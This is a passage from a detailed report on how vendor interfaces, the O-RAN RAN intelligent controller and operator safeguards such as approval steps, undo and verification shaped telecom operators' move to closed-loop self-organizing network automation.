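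The tendency probably grows as the software improves. If 1 in 1,000 proposals were harmful, an engineer who reviews 200 a day would see a harmful one about once a week. At 1 in 100,000, the level at which closing the loop becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, one would appear every 500 working days, or about two years, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long.

An operator could find out how much its approval step achieves by recording how often engineers reject or change proposals, and why. No operator seems to have published such figures. A low rejection rate could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is paying attention. Adding a few deliberately bad proposals would show which was true, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because the people checking it would then stop trusting the system.

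## How did vendors' interests affect SON and the RAN intelligent controller?

Equipment vendors wrote most of the algorithms that engineers had to judge, and they controlled the connections that any competing software needed. Both advantages stem from 3GPP's decision, when it standardized SON, to specify the messages that base stations and management systems exchange and leave the calculations to the vendors. 4G Americas, an association of operators and vendors, explained in July 2011 that 3GPP kept the management interfaces generic "to leave room for innovation on different vendor implementations".

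The decision was defensible because no operator had opened a commercial 4G network in 2008, and a standard algorithm could have locked in a poor method before anyone had tried it. It also suited the vendors, who take part in 3GPP's work and could now compete on their algorithms. But 4G Americas warned that operators that mixed vendors would have to watch their key performance indicators (KPIs) closely to keep the network stable, because nobody could ensure identical algorithms in all base stations.

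### Selling SON with the base station

Distributed SON (D-SON) runs inside the base station, which makes it hard for an outside company to supply. Østerbø and Grøndalen thought operators were usually better off buying SON and equipment from the same vendor anyway, because they would deal with one company and know who was responsible if something failed. They made an exception for the small base stations that customers buy for their homes. An operator may have several makes of these, and a central program could keep them from interfering with each other.

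Independent firms sold centralized SON (C-SON) software, which had to read statistics from each equipment vendor's management system and send new settings back through it. According to 4G Americas, this required a specific partnership between the equipment vendor, the operator and possibly the software firm. Independent firms therefore needed help from equipment vendors whose own SON products competed with theirs.

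Two of these firms complained about the arrangement in The Mobile Network's *Building the intelligent network at Mobile World Congress 2013*. Steve Bowker, chief technology officer of Aircom, said vendors would not share their data. Barry Graham of Arieso said that 3GPP required vendors to share some data, but not the more detailed and interesting data, and that the vendors were "paranoid about people getting hands on that data".

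Both men were selling an alternative to the vendors' products, but Thorsten Robrecht of Nokia Siemens Networks (NSN), one of the vendors, partly agreed with them. He said that NSN's SON software could manage other companies' equipment by using the data 3GPP required, but that it worked better with NSN's own equipment. His remark was also a sales argument for buying everything from NSN.

A closed loop can perform worse when its data is less detailed. 4G Americas noted that a central SON server received filtered and condensed information, and that most management systems could deliver statistics every five minutes. A base station has measurements from individual phones and gets them much sooner. An engineer could therefore have had a good technical reason to distrust an outside firm's proposals, even if the firm's algorithm was excellent.

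The obstacles could be overcome. Celcite said in 2013 that its C-SON software was running on almost 20,000 3G base stations, including equipment from Ericsson, NSN and Huawei. AT&T had already deployed Intucell's software nationwide.

### The OSSii agreements

On 13 May 2013, Ericsson, Huawei and NSN announced the Operations Support Systems interoperability initiative (OSSii), under which they would license their management interfaces to each other. According to Pipeline, the agreement covered fault reports, performance statistics, configuration and basic event data from the radio and core networks. A C-SON product needs the statistics to find a problem and configuration access to correct it.

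Licences followed in early 2014. *NSN, Huawei make first move on OSS interface interoperability* (2014) describes the first, between those two companies. Converge Digest's *Ericsson Joins NSN and Huawei in OSS Interoperability* (2014) reports that Ericsson then signed with both. Ericsson also offered a remote service for testing whether other companies' products worked with its own.

The three founders agreed to charge each other fees on a "50/50 reciprocal basis", which presumably meant their payments would largely cancel out. The same terms applied to any new member with its own proprietary interfaces or test specifications. Everyone else would pay a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" fee, according to *Cisco, Tektronix partner with Ericsson on OSS platform* (Meyer, 2015). The companies did not publish the amounts, so it is unclear how much the fees added to the price of a SON system.

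Cisco licensed Ericsson's interfaces for its SON product in August 2015, more than two years after buying Intucell. The licence ran for three years, but Cisco's customers were making much longer commitments to their networks. A SON supplier that could lose access to Ericsson's interfaces was a riskier choice than the company that had built the base stations.

By July 2016, ZTE, NetScout, Ascom, Cisco and Anite had joined the initiative's founders, according to RCR Wireless' *OSS Interoperability Initiative geared toward simplifying deployment and management* (2016). But an early commentary, *NSN/Ericsson/Huawei MoU raises serious questions over the need for OSS standardization*, had warned that equipment vendors could use the initiative to impose their will on the market for management software.

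OSSii gave companies access to the vendors' interfaces but did not replace them with a common one. Suppose five independent SON firms each want to support three equipment vendors. They need 15 connections, and an update to one vendor's software can break five of them. With a common interface, each of the eight companies would build and maintain only one connection. OSSii still required all 15, though documentation and advance testing made each one cheaper.

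The agreements were also limited to the management systems. 4G base stations exchange load information and handover proposals over a direct link called X2, which 3GPP had fully specified. Mavenir, an American company trying to enter the radio network market, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that vendors kept X2 "locked or licensed". One operator's executive told Light Reading that getting X2 meant signing agreements with vendors and paying for integration. Ericsson replied that it provided interfaces that complied with the standard.

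Another operator source thought the issue was "blown out of proportion". Operators generally use one vendor per area, so the link between vendors' equipment matters mainly where two areas meet. Mavenir attributed this pattern to the closed interface. Both could be right, since an operator may prefer a single vendor in each area and still find it expensive to switch.

### The RAN intelligent controller

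In 2018, AT&T and several other operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to write specifications that would let them combine radio equipment and software from different companies. The RAN intelligent controller (RIC), the automation part of this plan, is meant to let any company's applications control the network without a separate deal with each equipment vendor.

Rao, Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Near-real-time RIC*, describe two controllers, a slower one for rApps and a faster one for xApps. The slower controller is part of service management and orchestration (SMO), the layer that manages the whole radio network. Rao and colleagues compare the rApps' work to C-SON and the xApps' work to D-SON. Four interfaces connect the parts:

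| Interface | Connects | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | rApps and the SMO platform | Network data for the rApps, and the changes they request |
| O1 | SMO platform and base station software | Statistics, faults and settings |
| A1 | Slower RIC and faster RIC | Policies and other information |
| E2 | Faster RIC and base station software | Rapid measurements, and control commands |

Suppose cell A covers a football stadium and cell B is its neighbour. With both controllers in place, a decision to steer traffic from A to B could go as follows:

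1. The base stations report their load over O1 every five minutes. An rApp reads the reports over R1 and finds that A was overloaded during the last three matches while B was half empty.
2. Before the next match, the rApp creates a policy. When A's load exceeds 80%, phones should move to B if they would still get at least 5 Mbit/s there. The slower RIC passes the policy to the faster one over A1.
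3. During the match, A's load rises to 85%. The base station sends measurements of individual phones over E2, and an xApp finds a phone that receives A at −95 dBm and B at −97 dBm. It estimates that the phone would get 8 Mbit/s on B.
4. The xApp sends a command over E2 to hand over that phone. The base station carries out the command or rejects it.
5. The next statistics arrive over O1. If too many calls dropped, the rApp makes the policy stricter.

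If the operator has only the slower RIC, the rApp can instead raise the cell individual offset (CIO) for handovers from A to B, from 3 dB to 5 dB, and lower the offset for handovers from B to A to match. The request goes over R1 to the SMO platform and then over O1 to the base stations. With a hysteresis of 2 dB, the phone in the example would move to B. But every other phone on A would also move if its signal from A is less than 3 dB stronger than its signal from B, including phones that would get a slower connection on B.

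The two designs also differ in where a person can intervene. An engineer could approve the rApp's policy or its new CIO hours before the match. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes xApps as running in closed loop and acting within a second, so nobody could approve the xApp's command in step 4. An operator that uses xApps can approve the policy and the application, but not the individual decisions. This may have made rApps easier to accept for operators that still wanted an approval step, although they have not given this as their reason.

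### The dispute over xApps

Ericsson decided not to support xApps. It told Light Reading in 2024 that "the functionality of xApps is provided by the RAN itself" and that it saw no benefit in adding them. Anders Vestergren, who heads Ericsson's network management business, said in Light Reading's *Ericsson clears SMO screen on AT&T's 'strict' open RAN* that rApps had performed almost as well as xApps in his laboratory tests and that he expected them to catch up with more tuning.

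Ericsson also cited "interoperability challenges", according to a 2024 article that Cenerva republished. Analysts and industry experts cited in the article said that specifications for the faster controller were less advanced than those for rApps.

Critics suspected that Ericsson wanted to protect its equipment sales. Cohere Technologies, a prominent xApp developer, sells software designed to increase the capacity of radios that operators already own, which could let them put off buying new ones from vendors such as Ericsson. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone praised the software after laboratory and field trials.

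Ericsson's claim that its base stations already do the work of xApps is plausible for functions such as load balancing, which vendors have long supplied as D-SON. But critics wanted operators to be able to choose another company's version, and the claim doesn't address that. Vestergren's laboratory result may hold for traffic that changes over minutes. It seems less likely to hold for every task, because an rApp that needs more than a second to respond can't react to a change that lasts half a second.

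The interoperability argument is stronger. The O-RAN Alliance's *Evolution of O-RAN Near-RT RIC toward 6G* (2025) lists problems for future work, including limits in the current interfaces between the two controllers, the need for several fast controllers to work together, and the relationship between the fast controller and SON. Equipment vendors also had reason to worry about who would be blamed if another company's xApp dropped calls on their base stations, particularly because applications can conflict with each other.

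Samsung had also based its strategy only on rApps. This is weak evidence for either explanation, because Samsung faced the same technical problems and also sells radios. The two explanations are compatible in any case. A company with a commercial reason to keep others out of its base stations has little incentive to help finish the interface that would let them in. Ericsson was active in the O-RAN Alliance, but the positions it lists include co-chairing the group responsible for the slower controller and its A1 and R1 interfaces.

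Nokia took the opposite position. It worked with AT&T on an open-source RIC and ran what Nokia (2020) called a limited live trial on AT&T's commercial 5G network in New York City. In March 2023, the companies announced another trial, in which xApps on Nokia's controller used the E2 interface on AT&T's network. Nokia (2023) described itself as the first major vendor to build E2 support into its equipment.

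Nokia had its own commercial reason to be open, because it supplied only one-third of AT&T's network and Ericsson supplied the rest. But in December 2023, less than nine months after the second trial, AT&T announced a $14 billion agreement with Ericsson that would remove Nokia's equipment from its network. AT&T's interest in xApps seemed to fade after that, and developers such as Cohere could not offer their xApps on Ericsson's platform.

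### Unfinished interfaces

Even an operator that preferred to avoid xApps needed O1 to combine one company's SMO platform with another's base stations. In October 2023, Vodafone (2023) announced a white paper on automation written with NTT Docomo. The two operators complained that O1 and other interfaces were not ready, and asked the industry to complete the specifications soon "to avoid prolonging vendor lock-in". Docomo knew the problem well because it had combined equipment from different vendors since the 4G era, according to its *Best Practices and Lessons Learned from Open and Intelligent RAN Commercial Deployment* (2025).

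Finished specifications would not have helped immediately with older equipment. In 2024, most networks in operation did not comply with O1. Ericsson's workaround was to connect its SMO platform to other vendors' management systems through the OSSii interfaces, which dated from a 2013 arrangement. Vestergren said this would allow some automation of other vendors' equipment.

In February 2024, Tommi Uitto, the head of Nokia's mobile networks business, said that any vendor supplying both the SMO platform and the base station software could create "sticky functionality" between them. For example, a vendor could offer an energy-saving feature that works fully only when both products come from the same company. Each interface would still comply with the specification, but an operator that replaced one product would lose the full feature. Nokia sells both, so its own customers could face this problem.

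### AT&T's route from Intucell to Ericsson

AT&T was one of the first operators to buy C-SON from an independent firm. Ericsson's *AT&T’s drive for open, automated networks*, published in September 2025, says that by the 2020s the operator had fragmented SON functions and proprietary systems that had brought benefits but become difficult to maintain. Another Ericsson account describes a similar pattern at many operators, which started with simple SON products, outgrew them and built their own tools around them, until customization and lock-in drove up costs. Ericsson has an interest in this account because it sells the replacement, but Cisco also named customization as a problem when it left the business in 2020.

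AT&T now insisted that all new equipment comply with O1. It also wanted a single SMO platform for the whole network because, Vestergren said, with two platforms "investing in automation would be exactly twice as expensive". Ericsson supplied that platform, the RIC inside it and the base station software, so AT&T bought nearly everything from one vendor. Open interfaces may make it easier for AT&T to replace a product later, but it had less variety in its suppliers than before.

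Applications gave other companies their main opportunity. In 2024, Ericsson was evaluating 53 rApps from 17 partners, and about 700 developers had registered on its site, according to Light Reading's *AT&T starts looking at third-party rApps for its 5G network*. One partner was the software arm of HCL, which had taken over Intucell's technology from Cisco and was now listing applications on an equipment vendor's platform.

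Light Reading asked whether Ericsson would charge developers fees like those Apple charges for phone apps. Vestergren rejected the comparison because network applications have only a couple of hundred developers and a similar number of possible customers. He also said developers had generally not needed to rewrite their applications for other companies' controllers, though each controller probably required some extra testing.

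AT&T also planned to turn its own automation tools into rApps, largely using Ericsson's services. It prioritized traffic steering, load balancing, energy saving, outage compensation and several other functions. Converge Digest reports that Ericsson's platform already managed some other companies' equipment over O1, including indoor systems from CommScope and Corning.

### What did AT&T's third-party rApp change?

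In July 2025, AT&T ran an outside developer's rApp on its live network. Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* (2025) says that the rApp had "successfully performed optimization activity" after extensive testing, and describes it as making changes to the network. The rApp worked through R1, so the SMO platform applied the changes for it. In principle, such an rApp could change any setting that the platform exposes to it, such as a CIO, an antenna tilt or a cell's transmission power.

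Neither Ericsson nor AT&T (2025) disclosed which settings the application changed, how many cells it affected, who developed it or whether an engineer approved the changes. Sbeglia Nin writes in *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* that the application optimized the network "in real-time", following goals set in policies. But she notes that rApps typically act over minutes to hours, which would leave an engineer enough time to approve a change. The deployment therefore doesn't show that AT&T trusted the application to run in a closed loop.

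Before this deployment, AT&T had bought SON software from an outside company, Intucell, which said the software had been changing AT&T's live network automatically since 2012. The standard interface was new, and it should make the application easier to replace or to use on another operator's network. Ericsson presented the deployment as part of a move away from "closed, single-vendor" SON, which describes D-SON well but not the system AT&T had bought from Intucell.

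AT&T's partners have also tested an AI-generated rApp. UKTIN's *AT&T, Aira Technologies and Ericsson mark an rApp world first* reports that the test took place at Ericsson's laboratory, in an environment that closely matched AT&T's network. The rApp therefore did not control any customers' phones.

### The RIC in 2026

Operators have adopted the faster controller more slowly than they expected. Rao and colleagues surveyed 35 operators and other network providers in February 2021 and found that 31% planned to deploy one by 2023 and another 31% by 2026. The researchers warned that these dates could prove optimistic. The operators named complex deployment, immature technology and integration with older systems as the most severe challenges.

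*Open Network Index* (Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel, 2026) surveyed 50 large operators between March and May 2026. The study was a partnership with Dell, which sells servers for open networks.

| Type of Open RAN in use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 32% | 34% |
| From a single established equipment vendor | 16% | 24% |
| From several vendors | 8% | 8% |

Open RAN is the general name for radio networks built to these open specifications. With 50 respondents, 8% is four operators. Attwood and colleagues write that much of the early excitement about combining vendors has faded, as new suppliers failed to establish themselves and operators limited their investment. Most of the recent growth came from operators buying open interfaces from one established vendor, as AT&T did.

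These figures do not show how many RICs are in live use, because an operator can have Open RAN without a RIC, and Ericsson's platform can also manage older networks. Operators are still interested in the faster controller. In the same survey, 72% expected to run AI functions there, compared with 58% for the slower controller or the management layer. Given how the 2021 plans turned out, these expectations are better evidence of interest than of future deployments.

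Ericsson and Nokia have agreed to list their rApps on each other's platforms, according to Converge Digest's *Nokia and Ericsson open rApp Ecosystems for Autonomous Networks*. The agreement relies on R1 and covers traditional networks as well as Open RAN. It does not cover xApps, so it does not settle the 2024 dispute. TechAfrica News' *Ericsson Showcases AI-Powered Autonomous Networks at MWC 2026 with EIAP and rApps* (March 2026) reported Ericsson's claim that its platform and rApps led the market in commercial deployments.

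The way vendors sell rApps may also affect trust. Analysys Mason's *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (2026) reports high expectations that subscriptions will become the usual model, partly because suppliers need to keep updating their AI models. Subscriptions give operators the newest version, but each update makes the previous version's record of safe changes a less reliable guide to how the rApp will behave.

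### Distrust, or cost and lack of choice?

Closed interfaces probably slowed adoption mainly by making SON more expensive and limiting the choice of suppliers. An operator with three equipment vendors had to connect a C-SON product to three management systems, maintain those connections through every software update and, after 2013, pay for licences. AT&T could afford this more easily than smaller operators could. The alternative was to use each vendor's own SON, which avoided most of the integration but tied the operator to that vendor.

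Closed interfaces explain the approval step less well. AT&T let Intucell's software act automatically in 2012, before OSSii existed. Some engineers switched off D-SON neighbour functions even though these came from the same vendor as their base stations and needed no outside access. Open interfaces would have let the engineers buy a replacement but would not have made the original functions more reliable.

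Equipment vendors kept their SON algorithms secret, which gave operators more reason to distrust them. The RIC's R1 interface specifies how an rApp obtains data and requests changes, but the rApp's developer can still keep its algorithm secret.

The interfaces affected trust indirectly. A C-SON product with less detailed data would make worse decisions, so its users had reason to check them. Limited choice also made it harder to compare two products on similar cells, which would have been one of the better ways to find out whether either could be trusted to run without approval.

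If rApps really are portable, operators could also pool their records of changes that caused no problems, provided they ran the same version under similar conditions. An operator in a dense city might reasonably give less weight to results from the countryside.

Openness also makes trust harder, as Østerbø and Grøndalen recognized in 2012. If an rApp from one company sends a bad setting through a second company's platform to a third company's base station, all three may deny responsibility. An operator that buys everything from Ericsson has less choice, but it knows which company to contact when the network fails.

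## Which safeguards persuaded operators to remove the approval step?

In September 2010, two years after their first detailed requirements, operators published a fuller list of the controls they wanted over SON. In *NGMN Top OPE Recommendations* (2010), the NGMN Alliance called for vendors to introduce the software in a controlled way "to build trust and confidence in automation and avoid massive operational impact" (OPE stands for operational efficiency).

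### The controls operators asked for

The operators discussed the drawbacks of only one control, the permitted range for each setting. The other drawbacks in this table are inferred from how the controls work.

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Break points, where the software waits for staff to continue or stop | A bad change that an engineer would recognize | Delay and staff time |
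| A permitted range for each setting | Extreme values caused by bad data or a software error | Improvements outside the range |
| An off switch for each site and cell | A function that works in most places but fails in a few | Outdated settings, if nobody switches the function back on |
| A log of all changes | Problems that engineers can't trace to a change | Little, apart from the time to read it |
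| Limits on harm to other key performance indicators (KPIs) | A gain in one statistic that worsens another | Changes that would have done more good than harm |
| Fallback to a saved earlier state | A bad change that has already taken effect | Good changes made since then |

The NGMN Alliance acknowledged that a narrow range could reduce the benefits of SON and that having no range could allow side effects. It left operators and vendors to find a compromise for each use. In the earlier example, a phone moved from cell A to cell B only if the cell individual offset (CIO) was above 4 dB. An operator that capped the offset at 4 dB would have kept that phone on a fading cell.

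A range also applies to each setting separately, so it can allow a bad combination. For example, with a hysteresis of 2 dB, an offset of 3 dB in each direction would be within the cap. But the two offsets add up to 6 dB, more than twice the hysteresis, so phones could bounce between the cells.

For handover tuning, the operators specified how to apply the limits on other KPIs. The software keeps a change if it improves the target statistic and the others stay within an acceptable range, and reverses it if performance gets worse. For example, if the limit for ping-pong handovers is 5%, the software would keep a change that prevents dropped calls but raises ping-pongs from 3% to 4%. The next change could raise them to 5%, so a series of acceptable changes can use up the whole margin.

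The operators also wanted a safe default for energy saving. A base station in standby had to restart by itself if it lost its connection to the management system or to neighbouring base stations. An unnecessary restart would waste some electricity, but a base station that stayed in standby could leave people without service.

### From recommendations to closed loop

The 2010 recommendations require vendors to demonstrate that each algorithm is robust, for example in simulations under varied conditions, and to supply a method for acceptance testing. They do not specify how many good changes an operator should see before removing a break point. Together with later practice, the requirements suggest four stages for a function that tunes the CIO.

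In the first stage, the software reads live data but only makes recommendations. If a pair of cells loses nine connections a day, for example, it might propose raising an offset from 3 to 5 dB and predict that the losses will fall to six. Engineers check the data, which can reveal a faulty counter, and decide whether the proposal makes sense. They can't test the prediction because nobody makes the change. The software is ready for the next stage when its data are reliable and engineers find most of its proposals sensible. If they don't, it goes back to the vendor.

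In the second stage, engineers approve changes and compare the results with the predictions. The NGMN Alliance wanted vendors to give operators a prediction to preview before each change. One pair of cells provides little evidence. If its losses fall by 21, from 63 one week to 42 the next, chance alone would typically make two such weeks differ by about 10 (√(63 + 42)). Across 100 similar pairs, the drop would be 2,100 and the typical chance difference only about 100. The operator can move on if the measured gains match the predictions across many pairs, other KPIs stay within their limits and engineers seldom have to correct a proposal. If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, the operator returns the function to making recommendations only.

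At Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator that built its network from scratch, staff can remove the approval step for one kind of repair at a time. RCR Wireless News' *Two examples of leveraging automation in network operations* describes how the management console recommends an automated fix for a fault and shows how often the fault has occurred and what the fix achieved. Staff can then tick a box to let the software trigger that fix automatically.

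In the third stage, the function runs in a closed loop in a limited area, while engineers leave similar cells elsewhere unchanged for comparison. The area has to resemble the rest of the network, because a month of testing in quiet suburbs reveals little about how the function would perform at a stadium. AT&T and the University of Texas hold a patent on choosing such places. *Change roll out in wireless networks* (Ge, Mahimkar and colleagues, 2019) describes selecting test locations by comparing features such as equipment, software, radio settings, user numbers and user movement.

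According to Nokia's *A leading operator in the Middle East enhances 5G radio network quality*, the operator ran closed-loop SON in a capital city on Nokia's 4G and 5G equipment, and planned to add other vendors' equipment there next. Before extending a function further, an operator would want it to outperform comparison cells through busy hours, weekends and at least one unusual event. If the function breached a KPI limit, the operator would go back to approving its changes.

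In the fourth stage, the function runs across the network and staff monitor it. A software update or a new type of base station can send it back to an earlier stage, because its previous record no longer fully applies. A sudden rise in the number of changes that have to be reversed can also send it back. The 2010 recommendations let the operator disable individual parts of a function and do that work manually. An operator could, for instance, suspend changes where two vendors' areas meet and leave the rest running. This is milder than 3GPP's 2008 procedure, in which the operator returned to manual operation.

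SON functions can be at different stages, and a single function can be at more than one. Nokia's *Multinational operator enhances user experience in large-scale multivendor network* describes an operator that ran three SON functions in both open and closed loop.

### Checking a change after making it

Once operators stop approving changes in advance, something has to detect the bad ones afterwards. *A scoring method for the verification of configuration changes* (2015) distinguishes this verification from the coordination of SON functions, which resolves known conflicts before a change. Verification measures the combined effect of changes already made, so it can also reveal conflicts that nobody anticipated.

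Undo, which returns changed settings to an earlier stable state, reduces the damage from a bad change. Suppose the loss from a failure is proportional to how long a bad setting stays in place, and undo shortens that time from a week to two hours, a factor of 84. In the earlier model, the loss from a failure then falls from 100,000 times the gain from one change to about 1,200 times. By the rule of three, the operator then needs about 3,600 changes without a failure instead of 300,000.

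That calculation assumes that the software detects the failure and that restoring the setting ends the harm, but neither is certain. AT&T reversed its faulty change within two hours in February 2024, but its network took over ten more hours to recover.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Nokia developed a verification method with three steps, which Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, describe as follows:

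1. The software selects the cells that a change may have affected, usually the changed cell and its direct neighbours. It can add more cells in busy areas and known trouble spots.
2. It compares these cells' KPIs with a profile of their normal behaviour.
3. If the area performs abnormally, it prepares to restore the changed cell's earlier settings, starting with the changes most likely to have caused the problem.

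In their example of the second step, a cell's handover success rate ranged from 99.1% to 99.9% across six readings during normal operation, then fell to 90.2%. The software converts the drop to a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations, and gets −2.26, which counts as clearly abnormal.

The method includes the new value in the average and standard deviation, so one very bad result also widens the range that counts as normal. With seven values, the score cannot fall below about −2.27, and a success rate of 50% would score almost the same as 90.2%. Measured against the six normal values alone, 90.2% would be about 31 standard deviations below average. A longer record of normal operation reduces this problem.

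The verification software also needs a suitable waiting period before it reverses a change. Some SON functions try several settings in turn, and performance may dip before it improves. If the software restores the old setting at the first dip, the function never reaches the better one. But if it waits too long, more changes accumulate and the cause of the dip becomes harder to identify.

Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa address this with a running average that gives more weight to extreme scores:

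**new state = α × current score + (1 − α) × previous state**

In their simulations, α was 0.2 for scores within one standard deviation of normal, 0.4 between one and two, and 0.8 beyond two. An area became ready for verification when its cells' average state fell below −1.75. In an area with a single cell whose state is 0, a score of −2.6 would lower the state to −2.08 at once and start verification. Repeated scores of −1.5 would lower it to −0.6, then −0.96, and gradually towards −1.5, never reaching the threshold. The method tolerates temporary dips, but with these values it would also miss a moderate, permanent loss of quality.

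The researchers simulated 32 cells and 1,500 users and gave nine of the cells outdated antenna and power settings. They report that verification worked better with the running average than with the raw performance values. This is encouraging, but the simulated users were spread evenly and walked at random, so the test included no stadium crowds.

### Why undo may blame the wrong change

*A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a network of nine cells. SON functions have changed the settings of cells 2, 4 and 7, and an energy-saving function has shut down cell 6. Cells 3 and 8 now perform badly.

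Cell 8 is in the area around cell 7, so the change at cell 7 may have caused cell 8's poor performance. Cell 3 is in the areas around both cell 2 and cell 4, so the change at either one could be responsible. If the software reversed both changes together and cell 3 recovered, there would be no way to tell which change had been harmful. The software therefore plans two time slots. It can reverse the changes at cells 2 and 7 first, measure again, and reverse the change at cell 4 if cell 3 is still performing badly. Or it can start with cells 4 and 7 and leave cell 2 for later.

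Both plans assume that one of the three changes caused the trouble, but the cause may be the shutdown of cell 6. A cell's profile includes how well handovers to and from its neighbours normally work, so it becomes outdated when a neighbour is shut down. If that is the cause, the software could reverse all three changes without helping cells 3 and 8, and the network would lose settings that may have been improvements.

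The software could even treat an unrelated recovery as confirmation that it had reversed the harmful changes. For example, it might reverse the changes at cells 2 and 7 at 6 p.m., and cells 3 and 8 might recover by 8 p.m. because people had gone home.

Crowds can also cause the original problem. Tsvetkov and colleagues show data from a 4G cell near a stadium, where the number of connection attempts departed from its usual pattern mainly because of events. Restoring an old setting would not remove the crowd, so switching on another cell might be better.

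Their proposed solution treats cells that the operator can switch on and off separately from those that are always on. The software represents the cells as points and gives each link between neighbours a weight based on how abnormally the two cells are behaving. It then looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the always-on cells, called a Steiner tree, which may pass through switchable cells. The software allows the switchable cells in the tree to be on and turns off the others. It also uses the tree to decide which changes to consider undoing. Tsvetkov's (2017) dissertation, *Verification of Autonomic Actions in Mobile Communication Networks*, likewise allows both restoring old settings and switching cells on or off.

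The researchers also generated undo plans for a real 4G network on two dates:

| Date | Undo actions in the first slot | Undo actions in the second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2013 | 166 | 2 |
| 4 December 2013 | 52 | 0 |

They considered the number of actions in the first slot high. With so many actions waiting at once, the software is more likely to reverse good changes, particularly if cells are also being switched on or off. Spreading the actions over more slots would let it measure between them, but would leave harmful settings in place for longer. The plans don't show how many of the suspect changes were actually harmful, or give the total number of changes on each date, which would be needed to calculate a failure rate.

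Measuring between slots also takes time. Tsvetkov and colleagues note that statistics such as load and handover success are meaningful only when enough people are using the network, for example during the weekday peak. The software may have to wait until morning to judge a change made at 2 a.m., so the two hours in the earlier calculation is too short for many changes.

### How Elisa closed the loop

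Elisa, a Finnish operator, has described its transition in some detail. It sells its automation software to other operators, so it has a reason to present the results favourably.

According to Nokia's *The game changer*, Sami Komulainen took over network management at Elisa in 2008. Dropped calls and network faults were making headlines in Finland, and Elisa's management was thinking of outsourcing the work. Komulainen proposed automating it instead. His team spent the next 13 months recording network traffic and events, and for a long time had little to show management.

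Elisa first ranked faults by their effect on customers, how often they occurred and what they cost to fix, and concluded that the radio access network (RAN) was the best place to start. RCR Wireless News reports that the team also listed the steps needed to fix each common fault, which ranged from a single action to several options in escalating order. The software carried out the steps and then checked the cell's performance.

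The first version of Elisa's automated operations centre was ready in 2010, and Nokia says that closed-loop methods took another two years to become well established. The change so took Elisa about four years from the start of the project, compared with the four weeks that Celcite reported for some of its customers.

Closed-loop management of traffic load came later. Elisa built its own SON software after trying vendors' products and finding none that worked well enough, according to *Elisa is proud of its efficient SON* (2018). Mobile Europe's *Operator turns vendor as Elisa offers new SON solution to rivals* reported at the 2018 launch that the software had been running in Finland and Estonia for two years. The software made more than two million tests and 2,000 changes a day without human intervention, but Elisa has not published how many of those changes it had to reverse.

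Elisa's own staff wrote the rules. Kirsi Valtari, who ran the business that sold the software, told Mobile Europe that programmers and network engineers worked as one team. Many people moved from manual operations to developing the automation, and Elisa eventually had about 100 software developers in Finland. This removed two of the obstacles other operators faced. The algorithms were not kept secret from the people who relied on them, and at least some of the engineers whose work was automated had new work to do.

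A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Effectiveness of mobility robustness optimisation in a live LTE network*, describes how Elisa tested a new function. Most handover problems in its network were limited to certain pairs of cells, so the algorithm adjusted the cell individual offset (CIO) for each pair. In a trial on a cluster of live cells, it reduced lost radio connections by up to 40%. The thesis also found that reducing late handovers could increase early handovers and ping-pongs, so Elisa still had to decide how to balance them.

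The published results for the operations centre are impressive but hard to interpret. Nokia reports that incidents affecting customers fell by 73% and that the system now predicts and prevents 96% of all incidents. If the remaining 4% all affected customers, they would equal 27% of the old number, so the number of potential incidents would have risen almost sevenfold. This is possible because Elisa's customers used 40 times more data than ten years earlier. But the 96% may include minor incidents that customers would never have noticed. Elisa Polystar, the company's software business, reports a similar 71% fall in incidents but a much smaller 15% fall in customer complaints.

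Komulainen said that "in a way, we have a zero person NOC", referring to the network operations centre, which monitors for faults. None of these accounts lists which changes, if any, Elisa's staff still approve.

### Which safeguards changed operators' decisions?

The evidence consists of a handful of decisions that followed the introduction of a safeguard, and many statements from vendors that safeguards build trust. No operator seems to have published the clearest kind of evidence, a case in which it added one safeguard while keeping the approval step, then removed the step because of that safeguard.

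A record of good recommendations is the safeguard best supported by the evidence. The Western European operator in STL Partners' briefing left automatic countermeasures off until it trusted the software's recommendations. This is close to a direct account of the decision. Nokia's *Telecom Argentina boosts service quality and radio network performance with automation* says that many operators start by approving each recommendation, gain trust as they see improvements and then close the loop. Nokia sells the software, but its description matches the procedure operators wrote for themselves in 2008. Rakuten's tick box relies on the same kind of record.

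Limited trials, such as those at AT&T and Vodafone, also influenced decisions, but they are weaker evidence about the approval step than about the decision to use SON more widely. AT&T also considered measurement important enough to research it itself. In a collaboration between AT&T and Princeton University, Roy, Applegate and colleagues studied how SON's changes affected the service customers received (*Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions*).

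The evidence for reversibility comes mainly from Elisa. When its data showed that demand fell in the evening, the team decided to power down base stations overnight, confident that it could reverse the decision if demand rose. This reduced electricity consumption by up to 14%. The account is one executive's recollection, but it links a specific decision to reversibility. Powering up a base station is also much simpler than finding the harmful change among 166 possible ones.

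There is less evidence that limits on setting values persuaded operators. Telecom Argentina installed a function that compares the network's settings with a baseline and restores any value outside the allowed limits. It also protects special settings for places such as tunnels and stadiums. Nokia presents this as a way to gain trust in automation. But the operator's manager, Carlos Montemilone, praised the software for automating time-consuming work and didn't mention the safeguard. Telecom Argentina clearly wanted the safeguard, but might have removed the approval step without it.

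The public record on break points, change logs, KPI limits and automatic verification contains requirements, product descriptions and simulations, but no statement from an operator that any of these safeguards persuaded it to remove the approval step. They may still have mattered, since an operator that required a change log before buying a system would be unlikely to announce it publicly. Break points are the approval step itself, so they could lead to a closed loop only if operators used the time to gather evidence.

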